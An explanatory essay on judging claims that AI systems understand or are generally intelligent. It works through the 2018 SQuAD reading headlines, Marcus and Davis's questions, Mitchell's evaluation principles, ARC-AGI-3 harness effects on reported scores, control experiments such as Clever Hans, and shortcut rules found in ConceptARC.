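# How to assess claims that an AI system understands or is generally intelligent

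## The questions researchers ask of AI results

Claims that an AI system reads, reasons, understands or is generally intelligent usually rest on a test. Developers give the system a set of tasks, compare its score with a human score, and describe the result in words used for human abilities. Researchers have proposed several lists of questions to ask about such claims. The best known are six questions published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2019, and six principles published by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in 2025.

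Marcus and Davis started from the news in January 2018 that Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba had each built a program that beat the human score on a Stanford University reading test. Newsweek's headline was "Robots Can Now Read Better than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". WTKR's *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018), a republished CNN story, quoted Alibaba as saying that no machine had outperformed people on such a test before. Fortune republished Bloomberg's report as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Microsoft announced that its AI could read a document and answer questions about it as well as a person.

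### The reading test behind the headlines

The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a run of words that appears in the paragraph. For example, a system asked what causes precipitation to fall has to pick out "gravity" from a paragraph explaining that precipitation "falls under gravity".

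Developers trained their systems on 87,599 of these questions. The Stanford team kept another 9,533 back and ran the finished systems on them. (Fortune's report that Alibaba's program had answered more than 100,000 questions seems to count the training material too.) Two rules turn the answers into scores. Exact match gives credit only when the system's words are the same as a reference answer, leaving aside punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the system found:

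F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0. Not counting "the", precision is 1 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is about 0.67.

Microsoft's system, R-NET, scored 82.65% on exact match and Alibaba's scored 82.44%, against a human score of 82.304%. Over 9,533 questions, Microsoft's lead over people was about 33 questions and Alibaba's was about 13. Both systems still trailed people on F1, with Microsoft's at roughly 88.5 and Alibaba's at 88.6, against 91.2. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says AI passed the human F1 score in September 2018, eight months after the headlines.

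The human score measures how well one crowdworker's answer matched those of others. The Stanford team had at least three crowdworkers' answers to each test question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second as the human's attempt and marked it against the others. A system could match any of the answers, so the person had one fewer to match. Most of the human "errors" came from people including more or fewer words in the same answer, as with the monsoon trough, and few came from real disagreement. Training on tens of thousands of crowdworkers' answers probably helps a system start and end its answers where crowdworkers do, which would explain why the machines passed people on exact match first.

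The workers earned $9 an hour at a recommended pace of five questions every two minutes, or 24 seconds and six cents per answer. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a case in which one person named Edinburgh as the home of the Scottish Parliament and two others named the parliament building, which lowered the human score. It also quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who said the Stanford team had collected the human answers to check the dataset's quality rather than people's abilities.

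The human score on SQuAD varies considerably with the method used to measure it. The 2016 SQuAD paper reports 77.0% exact match for the first release, while the 82.304% quoted in the news is for a revised version. *NewsQA* (2016), a paper on a rival test, used a different procedure and put human F1 on SQuAD at 0.807, compared with the 0.905 reported by SQuAD's makers. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) thought the original figure was probably too low because it was based on a single person's answers. Since the human score can change by five or ten points between procedures, a lead of a third of a point cannot support a claim about people in general.

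### Marcus and Davis's six questions

Marcus objected on the day the story broke. The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs* reports his complaint that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages, which falls short of understanding them. He and Davis developed the point in their book *Rebooting AI*. In *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay adapted from the book, Marcus offers a short story as a test. Two children, Chloe and Alexander, go for a walk and see a dog and a tree. Alexander also sees a cat and points it out to Chloe, who goes to pet it.

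Marcus and Davis argue that inferring what a writer leaves unsaid is at the heart of reading, and that SQuAD never tested it. In a passage where Chloe goes to pet a cat, the answer to "Who went for a walk?" is in the text, but readers have to infer that Chloe saw the cat from the fact that she went to pet it. The text also doesn't state whether the cat frightened her.

Their argument here rests on the design of the test. The answers to the two harder questions are yes and no, and neither word is in the story, so a system that can only highlight text cannot give them, whatever it may have learned. SQuAD therefore could not have shown whether R-NET made such inferences. The task is somewhat harder than "highlighting" suggests, though. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 of the questions by hand, they found that all of them reworded the text in some way, about 14% required the reader to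 combine several sentences, and 9% called for knowledge of the world. Still, their own simple statistical model chose the right sentence 79% of the time. It found the exact answer for only about 40% of questions, and many of its errors came from choosing the wrong start or end point within the right sentence.

From this case and others like it, Marcus and Davis drew six questions for anyone who reads about a success in AI:

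1. Leaving the rhetoric aside, what did the system actually do?
2. How general is the result? A "reading" task may cover all of reading or a thin slice of it.
3. Can outsiders try the system on examples of their own?
4. If the report says the system is better than humans, which humans, and by how much?
5. How far does success at this task take the field toward genuine AI?
6. How robust is the system? Would it work on other data without a great deal of retraining, as a driverless car trained by day would have to work at night or in snow?

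The strength of these questions is that a newspaper reader can apply most of them to a press release. They were enough to dismiss the 2018 story quickly. But all six guard against claiming too much. None covers what evidence would show that a system has the claimed ability, or whether a system might have it despite a poor result.

### Mitchell's six principles

R-NET did one job, but by the time Mitchell drew up her list, the systems under discussion were language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. The models of 2025 would write an answer to almost any question, including those in school and professional examinations, and developers now reported scores on dozens of benchmarks at once.

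Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, presented her principles in an invited talk at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. *AI Magazine* published them in 2026 as "Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models". Her account of the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, begins with reasons why a benchmark score can overstate what a model can do.

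Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a system's training data. If a question was in the training data, the model may be repeating an answer. Near copies matter because a model can assemble an answer from similar questions without having the general skill.

A shortcut is a strategy that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. On SQuAD, for example, a program could answer a "when" question by giving the nearest date.

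A construct is the general ability a test is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension or reasoning. A test has construct validity to the degree that its score reflects that ability and not something else. Holding back the test questions, as the Stanford team did, protects against contamination but does not improve construct validity, because a system can still answer new questions using a shortcut it has already learned.

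How often scores mislead is less settled. In her account of the talk Mitchell writes that benchmark performance rarely predicts a model's capabilities in the real world; the abstract of Mitchell's printed article says only that it often does a poor job of it. The milder statement is easier to defend, and the principles need no more than that:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in things that are not human.
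2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items, to find out whether success is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Separate performance, what a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying ability it has.
6. Study the failures, and welcome negative results.

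Mitchell took these principles from psychologists who study babies and animals. Like AI systems, these subjects cannot explain themselves, and observers are tempted to interpret their behavior too generously. She illustrates this bias with photographs of a smiling baby, monkey and robot. The baby is probably happy, but the same expression signals terror in the monkey and is a programmed motor movement in the robot. Fluent text has a similar effect on people who talk to chatbots, and Mitchell warns that scientists are susceptible too. Marcus and Davis tell readers to distrust the press release. Under Mitchell's principle, researchers who run the tests should also distrust their own first impressions.

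A control experiment is a test designed so that the claimed ability and a rival explanation predict different results. Mitchell thinks using such controls is perhaps the most important of her principles and the one AI researchers neglect most. Her classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

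Rajpurkar and colleagues soon ran something close to a control on SQuAD, their own benchmark. A system that reads should notice when a paragraph contains no answer, while one that only looks for a phrase of the right kind near the right words should choose a phrase anyway. They therefore added more than 50,000 questions that had no answer in the paragraph, each with a decoy. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name, and the decoy is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. They trained and tested three systems, not including R-NET, on the new version. The best reached an F1 of 66.3, where the same design had scored 85.8 on the old version. People scored 89.5, and a program that declined every question would have scored 48.9. These results are strong evidence that a system could score highly on the first SQuAD without checking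 whether the text supported its answer. They did not mark a lasting limit, since systems passed the human score on the new version in March 2019, ten months after the first results, according to the *AI Index*.

The same experiment shows that studying errors can be informative but can also easily mislead. When the systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers were exactly the decoy. About half of the wrong answers that people gave to those questions were the decoy too. The pattern shows that the decoys worked, but investigators can't tell from it alone whether a wrong answer came from keyword matching or careless reading. For that, they need evidence about how the system arrived at its answer.

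Marcus and Davis leave out the distinction between performance and competence. A system may fail a test because of the test's format rather than a lack of competence. For example, a program that can only highlight text fails any question whose answer is "yes".

The worry about names is much older than either list. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes a passage from Mitchell's writing in which McDermott argues that such a researcher has assumed what needs to be shown. He suggests calling the program's main loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

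### Three claims that reports run together

The sentence "this AI can read" can be interpreted in several ways, and each interpretation needs its own evidence. It may mean that a system got a certain score on a certain task, or that the system is able to read. Some readers will also take it to mean that the system is generally intelligent, or nearly so.

The 2018 claim about the task was sound when limited to saying that two systems slightly exceeded one human score, by one of two scoring rules, on questions the developers had not seen. The claim about ability requires a further inference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how evaluators measure performance with a task, a dataset and a metric, then infer from it whether the model has the capacity in question. Benchmark names make this inference easy to miss. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be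 assessed by current tests* quotes Mitchell as saying that surpassing humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from surpassing them at that ability.

A claim that an AI system lacks an ability involves the same inference, and needs the same evidence, as a claim that it has one. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) used a sentence about a trophy that would not fit a suitcase "because it was too small". To translate it into French, a machine has to work out what "it" refers to, and Collins wrote that nobody yet knew how to make one do so reliably. In a footnote, he reports that Davis told him in September 2020 that machines were now coping with about 90% of such problems. Collins replied that there were many similar problems they could not cope with. That may be true, but his case against the ability then had to rest on those other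 problems.

Microsoft did not claim general intelligence in 2018, but the talk of lost jobs came closer to such a claim. Newsweek was not the only source of that talk. WTKR reports that Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, thought a significant number of workers would probably lose their jobs to machines. A claim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability, is the hardest of the three to check because the term has several competing definitions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, say that there is still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and that this ambiguity feeds subjective claims. A reader has to find out which definition a claimant is using before judging whether a score supports or weakens the claim.

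## What the system actually did

Marcus and Davis's first question, what the system actually did, had a short answer in 2018: R-NET received a paragraph and a question and picked out a run of words. A language model in 2026 may take thousands of steps to finish a test, using software that somebody else wrote to manage what it remembers. Its score depends on that software and on many other choices, and few of them fit in a headline. To find out what happened, a reader has to rebuild the run from the report of it, which takes eight pieces of information:

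1. **Task.** What were the test items, and which set of them produced the score?
2. **Input.** What did the system receive: text, pictures, instructions, worked examples?
3. **Model.** Which version ran, at which settings, and can customers use the same one?
4. **Harness.** The harness is the software around a model in a test, which decides what it sees, remembers and can use. Who built it, and for what?
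5. **Tools.** Could the model run code, save files or search the web?
6. **Attempts.** Is the score from one run, an average, or the best of several?
7. **Cost.** How much did the run cost, and how many steps did the rules allow?
8. **People.** How much of the strategy did people supply, and had they seen the test items?

A result from September 2026 is good to practice on because the test's organizers published nearly all of this information. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation published two scores for Astra that day, 99.9% and 62.7%.

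### The games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based video games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

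One game, known only by the code tu93, is a maze in which the player has to reach a goal tile while disarming turrets. In another, g50t, the player can "rewind", which creates a ghost that repeats their earlier path. In later levels, the player has to plan several runs so that the ghosts hold switches open at the right moments. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that a player could not win by knowing a lot about the world.

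The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number human testers needed, so a system that wins every level can still score badly if it takes far more actions than they did.

The foundation made 25 of the games public. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models over the internet and another 55 for its own competition. Both of Astra's scores come from the semi-private games, so they aren't comparable with scores on the public games. It isn't clear which set is easier. The paper called the public games materially easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder.

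People play on a screen, while the models receive each board as text, with at least one character for each of the 4,096 cells. The standing instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They also include a request for the next action, but no explanation of the rules.

### Two harnesses and twelve runs

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so it can use material from earlier in a game only if the harness sends it again. The two harnesses differ in what they send.

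ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write. Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning (the text the model generates before its visible reply) from one request to the next. When the history gets long, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

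ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
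| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Across effort settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but stayed within about three points of each other with the adapter. On this benchmark, a report that gave Astra's effort setting but not the harness would therefore have omitted the more important factor.

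In the bottom row, where effort is set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. At that setting there is presumably little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the rise probably came from the adapter's other differences, such as compaction. Oddly, Astra did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of the working goes into private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

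Each cell in the table is a single run, since ARC Prize's policy is not to average. OpenAI's 99.9% is therefore the best of six adapter runs, and OpenAI notes on its launch page that its scores are the highest at any effort level. The technology site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. In ARC Prize's table, 99.9% is the score at high effort and 98.6% is the score at maximum effort. With one run each, a gap of 1.3 points is no reason to think that high effort works better than maximum effort, and "about 98%" would describe the adapter column more accurately than its best score.

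The adapter runs were also cheaper. Averaged over 55 games, the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game and the 62.7% run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a single run. The run costs are at retail prices and exclude what OpenAI spent on training.

### Why memory made such a difference

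OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's official testing, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These results puzzled the company because Sol could finish commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on July 29, attributes the low scores largely to the harness.

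After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That holds about 42 boards at most, and fewer when a move sets off an animation that takes several boards to show. In a game that needs hundreds of moves, Sol would lose the early experiments that had shown it what the keys did.

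OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games with two settings changed. It kept the private reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning, and it stuck to its strategies for longer. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the 38.3% doesn't show how much each one contributed.

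OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding that its model was better than its leaderboard score indicated. But the games and settings are public, so anyone can repeat the test, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra five weeks later showed the same effect on games that are not public. The explanation also fits how OpenAI trains its models. During training, they have access to their earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, so removing it puts them in a situation they were not trained for.

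In the study, the two settings multiplied the model's score on the public games by 2.9. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a blog post for developers, wrongly credits the harness with a roughly fivefold increase because it compares Sol's official score, 7.8%, with a score from the public games, 38.3%.

### Which harness is the fair one

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it barred specially built harnesses from the official leaderboard so that scores would reflect the model's intelligence and not that of the people preparing it for the test. According to its paper, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human play, with no contribution from the model. It also tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while looking at three of the games. On a variant of one game the researchers had not seen, Anthropic's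 model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another unseen game it scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that success with a hand-built harness does not carry over reliably to new games.

Giving every model the same instructions and interface also makes it easier to attribute differences in score to the models. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, since the Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs. On this view, if a model fails to write down what it will need later, that mistake should count against it.

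OpenAI replies that using the bare harness is also a choice, and that it handicaps its models. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, OpenAI retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction, and it argues that a test should match how people use a model. It adds that neither setting was designed for ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI has the better case about what Astra can do. ARC Prize's examples are about harnesses that contained knowledge of the games, put there by people, whereas the adapter contains none. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that the leaderboard should measure systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark and that are offered through a general-purpose interface. Astra with the adapter seems to fit that description. The human testers could also remember their thinking from one move to the next, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning after each move makes the comparison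 with people less equal.

The 62.7% from the Standard harness is more useful for ranking models from different companies and for outside inspection, even though it probably understates what Astra can do. An adapter built around one company's features cannot provide a common test, and if each company used its own adapter, the scores would partly reflect differences between the adapters. Outsiders can also read the notes that Astra wrote in the Standard harness, but not the private reasoning that the adapter preserved.

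ARC Prize has since decided to report both conditions, each with its own label. The labels still matter for newer models. In early December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a provider adapter.

### The comparison that mixed two harnesses

The figures that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, appear in a table on OpenAI's launch page alongside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. The other two scores came from the Standard harness, but the footnote omits this.

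TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected itself. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's score is still eight times Sol's, a very large improvement for a model released a few months later, but the mixed comparison made it look nearly thirteen times as high. These figures don't show how Sol would have done on the semi-private games with the adapter, though its 38.3% on the public games suggests that it would have scored well above 7.8%.

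ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had only a short time to test the model and ran it only at high effort. Astra's Standard score at its own "high" setting was 54.8%, but this is only roughly comparable to the Opus 5 figure because each company decides what "high" means.

Some reporters got the details right from the start. On launch day, Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both scores with their costs, and Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026), in the trade magazine R&D World, put the lower score in its headline. ARC Prize's post contained all the information they needed. A reader comparing two scores can likewise check whether the harness, the set of games and the effort setting match.

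The model tested can also differ from the one customers can use. TNW reports, citing Fortune, that OpenAI changed five figures on its launch page after publishing it. One was Sol's score on a test of hacking ability, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell. Because launch pages change, anyone who quotes one should note the date and, if possible, keep a copy.

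### When the model has tools

ARC Prize gave Astra no tools in either of the two main harnesses, though it concedes in its paper that a company could be running its own tools behind the interface, where outsiders cannot see them. Other researchers have let models write and run programs while playing, so their results apply to a different kind of system.

The clearest example is the Duke group's *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It starts with an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs, and adds only a log file in which the harness records every action and the resulting board. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, far more than a model can take in at once, so the model searches it with code. For instance, it might look up every move that changed the score, or write a simulation of the game and check it against the recorded moves.

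Fox and colleagues then removed parts of this setup to see which ones mattered. Their scores for GPT-5.5 on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, were:

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all tools | 41.2% |

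GPT-5.5 did about equally well with the log alone and with code alone. It did much better with both, because it could then run calculations over everything that had happened. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 0.43% in the official test without tools. That test used the semi-private games and a different limit on actions, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the 40-point gap.

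In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that modeled how the blocks move and used a standard search method to find routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. The program found the routes, but GPT-5.5 did the harder part of the work by figuring out the game's rules and writing the program. The accurate claim is that GPT-5.5 solved the maze with a Python interpreter and a complete record of play.

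The PRO-LONG results also show how much the number of attempts can change a score. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but scored 60.1% with the same tools when Fox and colleagues kept only the best of the five runs for each game. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 97.4%, the paper's most quotable figure, on the public games with a limit of 2,000 actions per game. That figure counts the better run for games that Fox and colleagues ran twice. With one run per game, the score was 94.6%, at a cost of about $1,500. With a limit of 500 actions, Fable 5 scored 82.1%, counting the better of two runs.

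People contributed relatively little strategy to these runs. The PRO-LONG instructions are about 30 lines. A rival harness, WorldModeler, has about 600 lines telling the model to build and maintain a simulation of each game. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, only slightly more than PRO-LONG's average. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation for m0r0 without such instructions, which is better evidence of its own ability than the same behavior would be under WorldModeler.

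ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a pathfinding program, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the board. ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and keeps them separate from its comparison with people because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

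## Whether success could come without understanding

A full record of a run shows what a system did, but it can still leave open whether the system relied on a shortcut, as programs could on SQuAD. Ruling that out takes control experiments. Designing one involves four steps:

1. Name the ability precisely enough to say what a system that has it would do.
2. List cheaper strategies that would also succeed on the existing test.
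3. Build items on which the ability and the cheaper strategies lead to different answers.
4. Give people the same items. If people who clearly have the ability fail them too, the items depend on something else.

### Clever Hans

The classic example of success without understanding is the horse Clever Hans, which Mitchell discusses in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 1904, people in Germany hailed Hans as the first thinking animal. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed to do sums, read a clock, recognize playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected that his trainer was signaling to him, but Hans could perform with the trainer absent, and a German board that studied him that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. According to the history Mitchell draws on, most of the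 scientists and doctors who took an interest were convinced.

Sending the trainer away had ruled out one rival explanation, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst thought that anyone who questioned Hans might give the answer away without meaning to. If Hans could add, he would not need the questioner to know the answer. But Hans failed when the questioner did not know it, and also when he could not see the questioner's face. By 1907 Pfungst had concluded that Hans used slight changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Questioners could not control these changes, and even Pfungst, who knew about them and tried to suppress them, gave the answers away.

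A control rules out only the alternative explanations that researchers have thought of, and it may itself be faulty. Mitchell's other example shows how long such a dispute can take to settle. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet show in which a circle tried to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the triangle. The researchers had controlled for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that infants prefer those who help.

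In 2012, a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, and that nothing bounced in the other episode. When they varied which episode included the bounce, the babies preferred the character from that episode. When the circle bounced in both, the babies split evenly. A member of the original group replied in 2015 that subtle differences in the new shows might have kept babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says that exchanges like this are common in psychology and rare in AI.

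### How much a pass is worth

A little arithmetic shows what controls add. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a system that understands passes a test 90% of the time, that a system using a shortcut passes 60% of the time, and that before the test the two explanations are equally likely. Out of 200 such systems, 100 understand and 100 use the shortcut. Of these, 90 and 60 pass, so 90 of the 150 that pass understand:

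P(understands | pass) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

Suppose a system is equally likely to understand a task or to rely on a shortcut, and that 90% of systems that understand pass a test, as do 60% of those that use the shortcut. A pass then raises the probability that the system understands from 50% to only 60%. If controls cut the shortcut's pass rate to 10%, a pass raises that probability to 90%.

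| | Passes if it understands | Passes with a shortcut | Probability of understanding after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Test with controls | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The system that understands does equally well on both tests. All the improvement comes from making the test harder to pass without understanding, which is different from making it harder in general. The last column depends on the assumption that understanding nearly always leads to a pass. If the test's format often causes systems that understand to fail, a failure is weaker evidence than the table indicates.

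A large number of items can make up for a weak test if the items are independent. Each pass on the ordinary test would then multiply the odds that the system understands by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so ten passes would multiply them by about 58 and raise the probability to 98%. But similar items are rarely independent, because a shortcut that works on one tends to work on the others. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shortcut suits this type of question, in which case it gets every item right, and that a system that understands either copes with the format on every item or fails on every item. Ten passes are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability that the system understands stays at 60%. Similarly, asking Hans a thousand more sums would not have shown whether he could add if the questioners knew the answers.

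Most real tests fall between these extremes. Before counting items, a reader should ask how many of them a single shortcut could solve.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, consists of puzzles on colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on one set of these puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that score this well find the same rules people do.

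The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model to state its rule along with the finished grid. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples but missed the concept, and those that did not fit the examples.

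In one puzzle, the solver has to pick the color in the middle of a line. Claude answered correctly, but its rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. The models received each color as a digit, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on, so they could sort colors by number even though the numbering was arbitrary.

When the grid was correct, o3 stated the intended rule 73% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 72%, compared with 91% for people.

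The human figure leaves out the 19% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If those are counted, only 74% of people's right answers came with a clearly stated intended rule, slightly more than for o3. It may be fairer to compare the share of right answers that came with a rule the team could identify as unintended or incorrect. That share was about 7% for people, 19% for Claude and 27% for the other two models. The human share would reach 26% only if every unclear rule were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely. People probably did rely on the intended concepts more often than the models did, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

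The comparison also falls short on the fourth step, because people saw colors while the models saw digits. People given digits might have sorted them too, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they were challenging the claim that a high score on these digit grids shows humanlike abstraction. Their evidence weakens that claim regardless of what people would do with digits.

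Also, a model's stated rule may not be how it solved the puzzle. In more than 90% of cases the rule matched the grid the model drew, even when the grid was wrong. That match would be expected whether the model had followed the rule or composed it to fit the grid, so evidence from inside the model would be needed to tell which happened. The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

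A small follow-up that didn't rely on the models' explanations replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". This removes any shortcut based on number order but leaves the puzzle unchanged. GPT-5.2's score on public puzzles from the original corpus, ARC-AGI-1, fell by about 14 points in each of two runs. The loss of number shortcuts could explain the drop, but so could the model's greater practice with the digit format. Either way, the original score overstated how well the model handles the same puzzles in a new notation.

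The results with images point in the other direction. This table shows the share of all 480 puzzles on which each model drew the right grid and the share on which it stated the intended rule. The models worked at medium reasoning effort with Python available. The rule figures for text puzzles are calculated from the published shares.

| | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
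|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, so some of their wrong grids came with a correct idea of the rule. On text, o3 scored 20 points higher than Claude on grids, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often, which a ranking by grid score would not show.

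These models date from 2025. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had found a large gap between people and GPT-4 on ConceptARC, which o3 had closed on text scores by 2025. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles, but only open-weight models, which anyone can download. It gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of asking for rules.

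The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. A model that had found the full rule and applied it carefully would solve all ten, so one correct grid was weak evidence that the model had done so. The figures also show that results on similar items are far from independent. If the model had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of puzzles.

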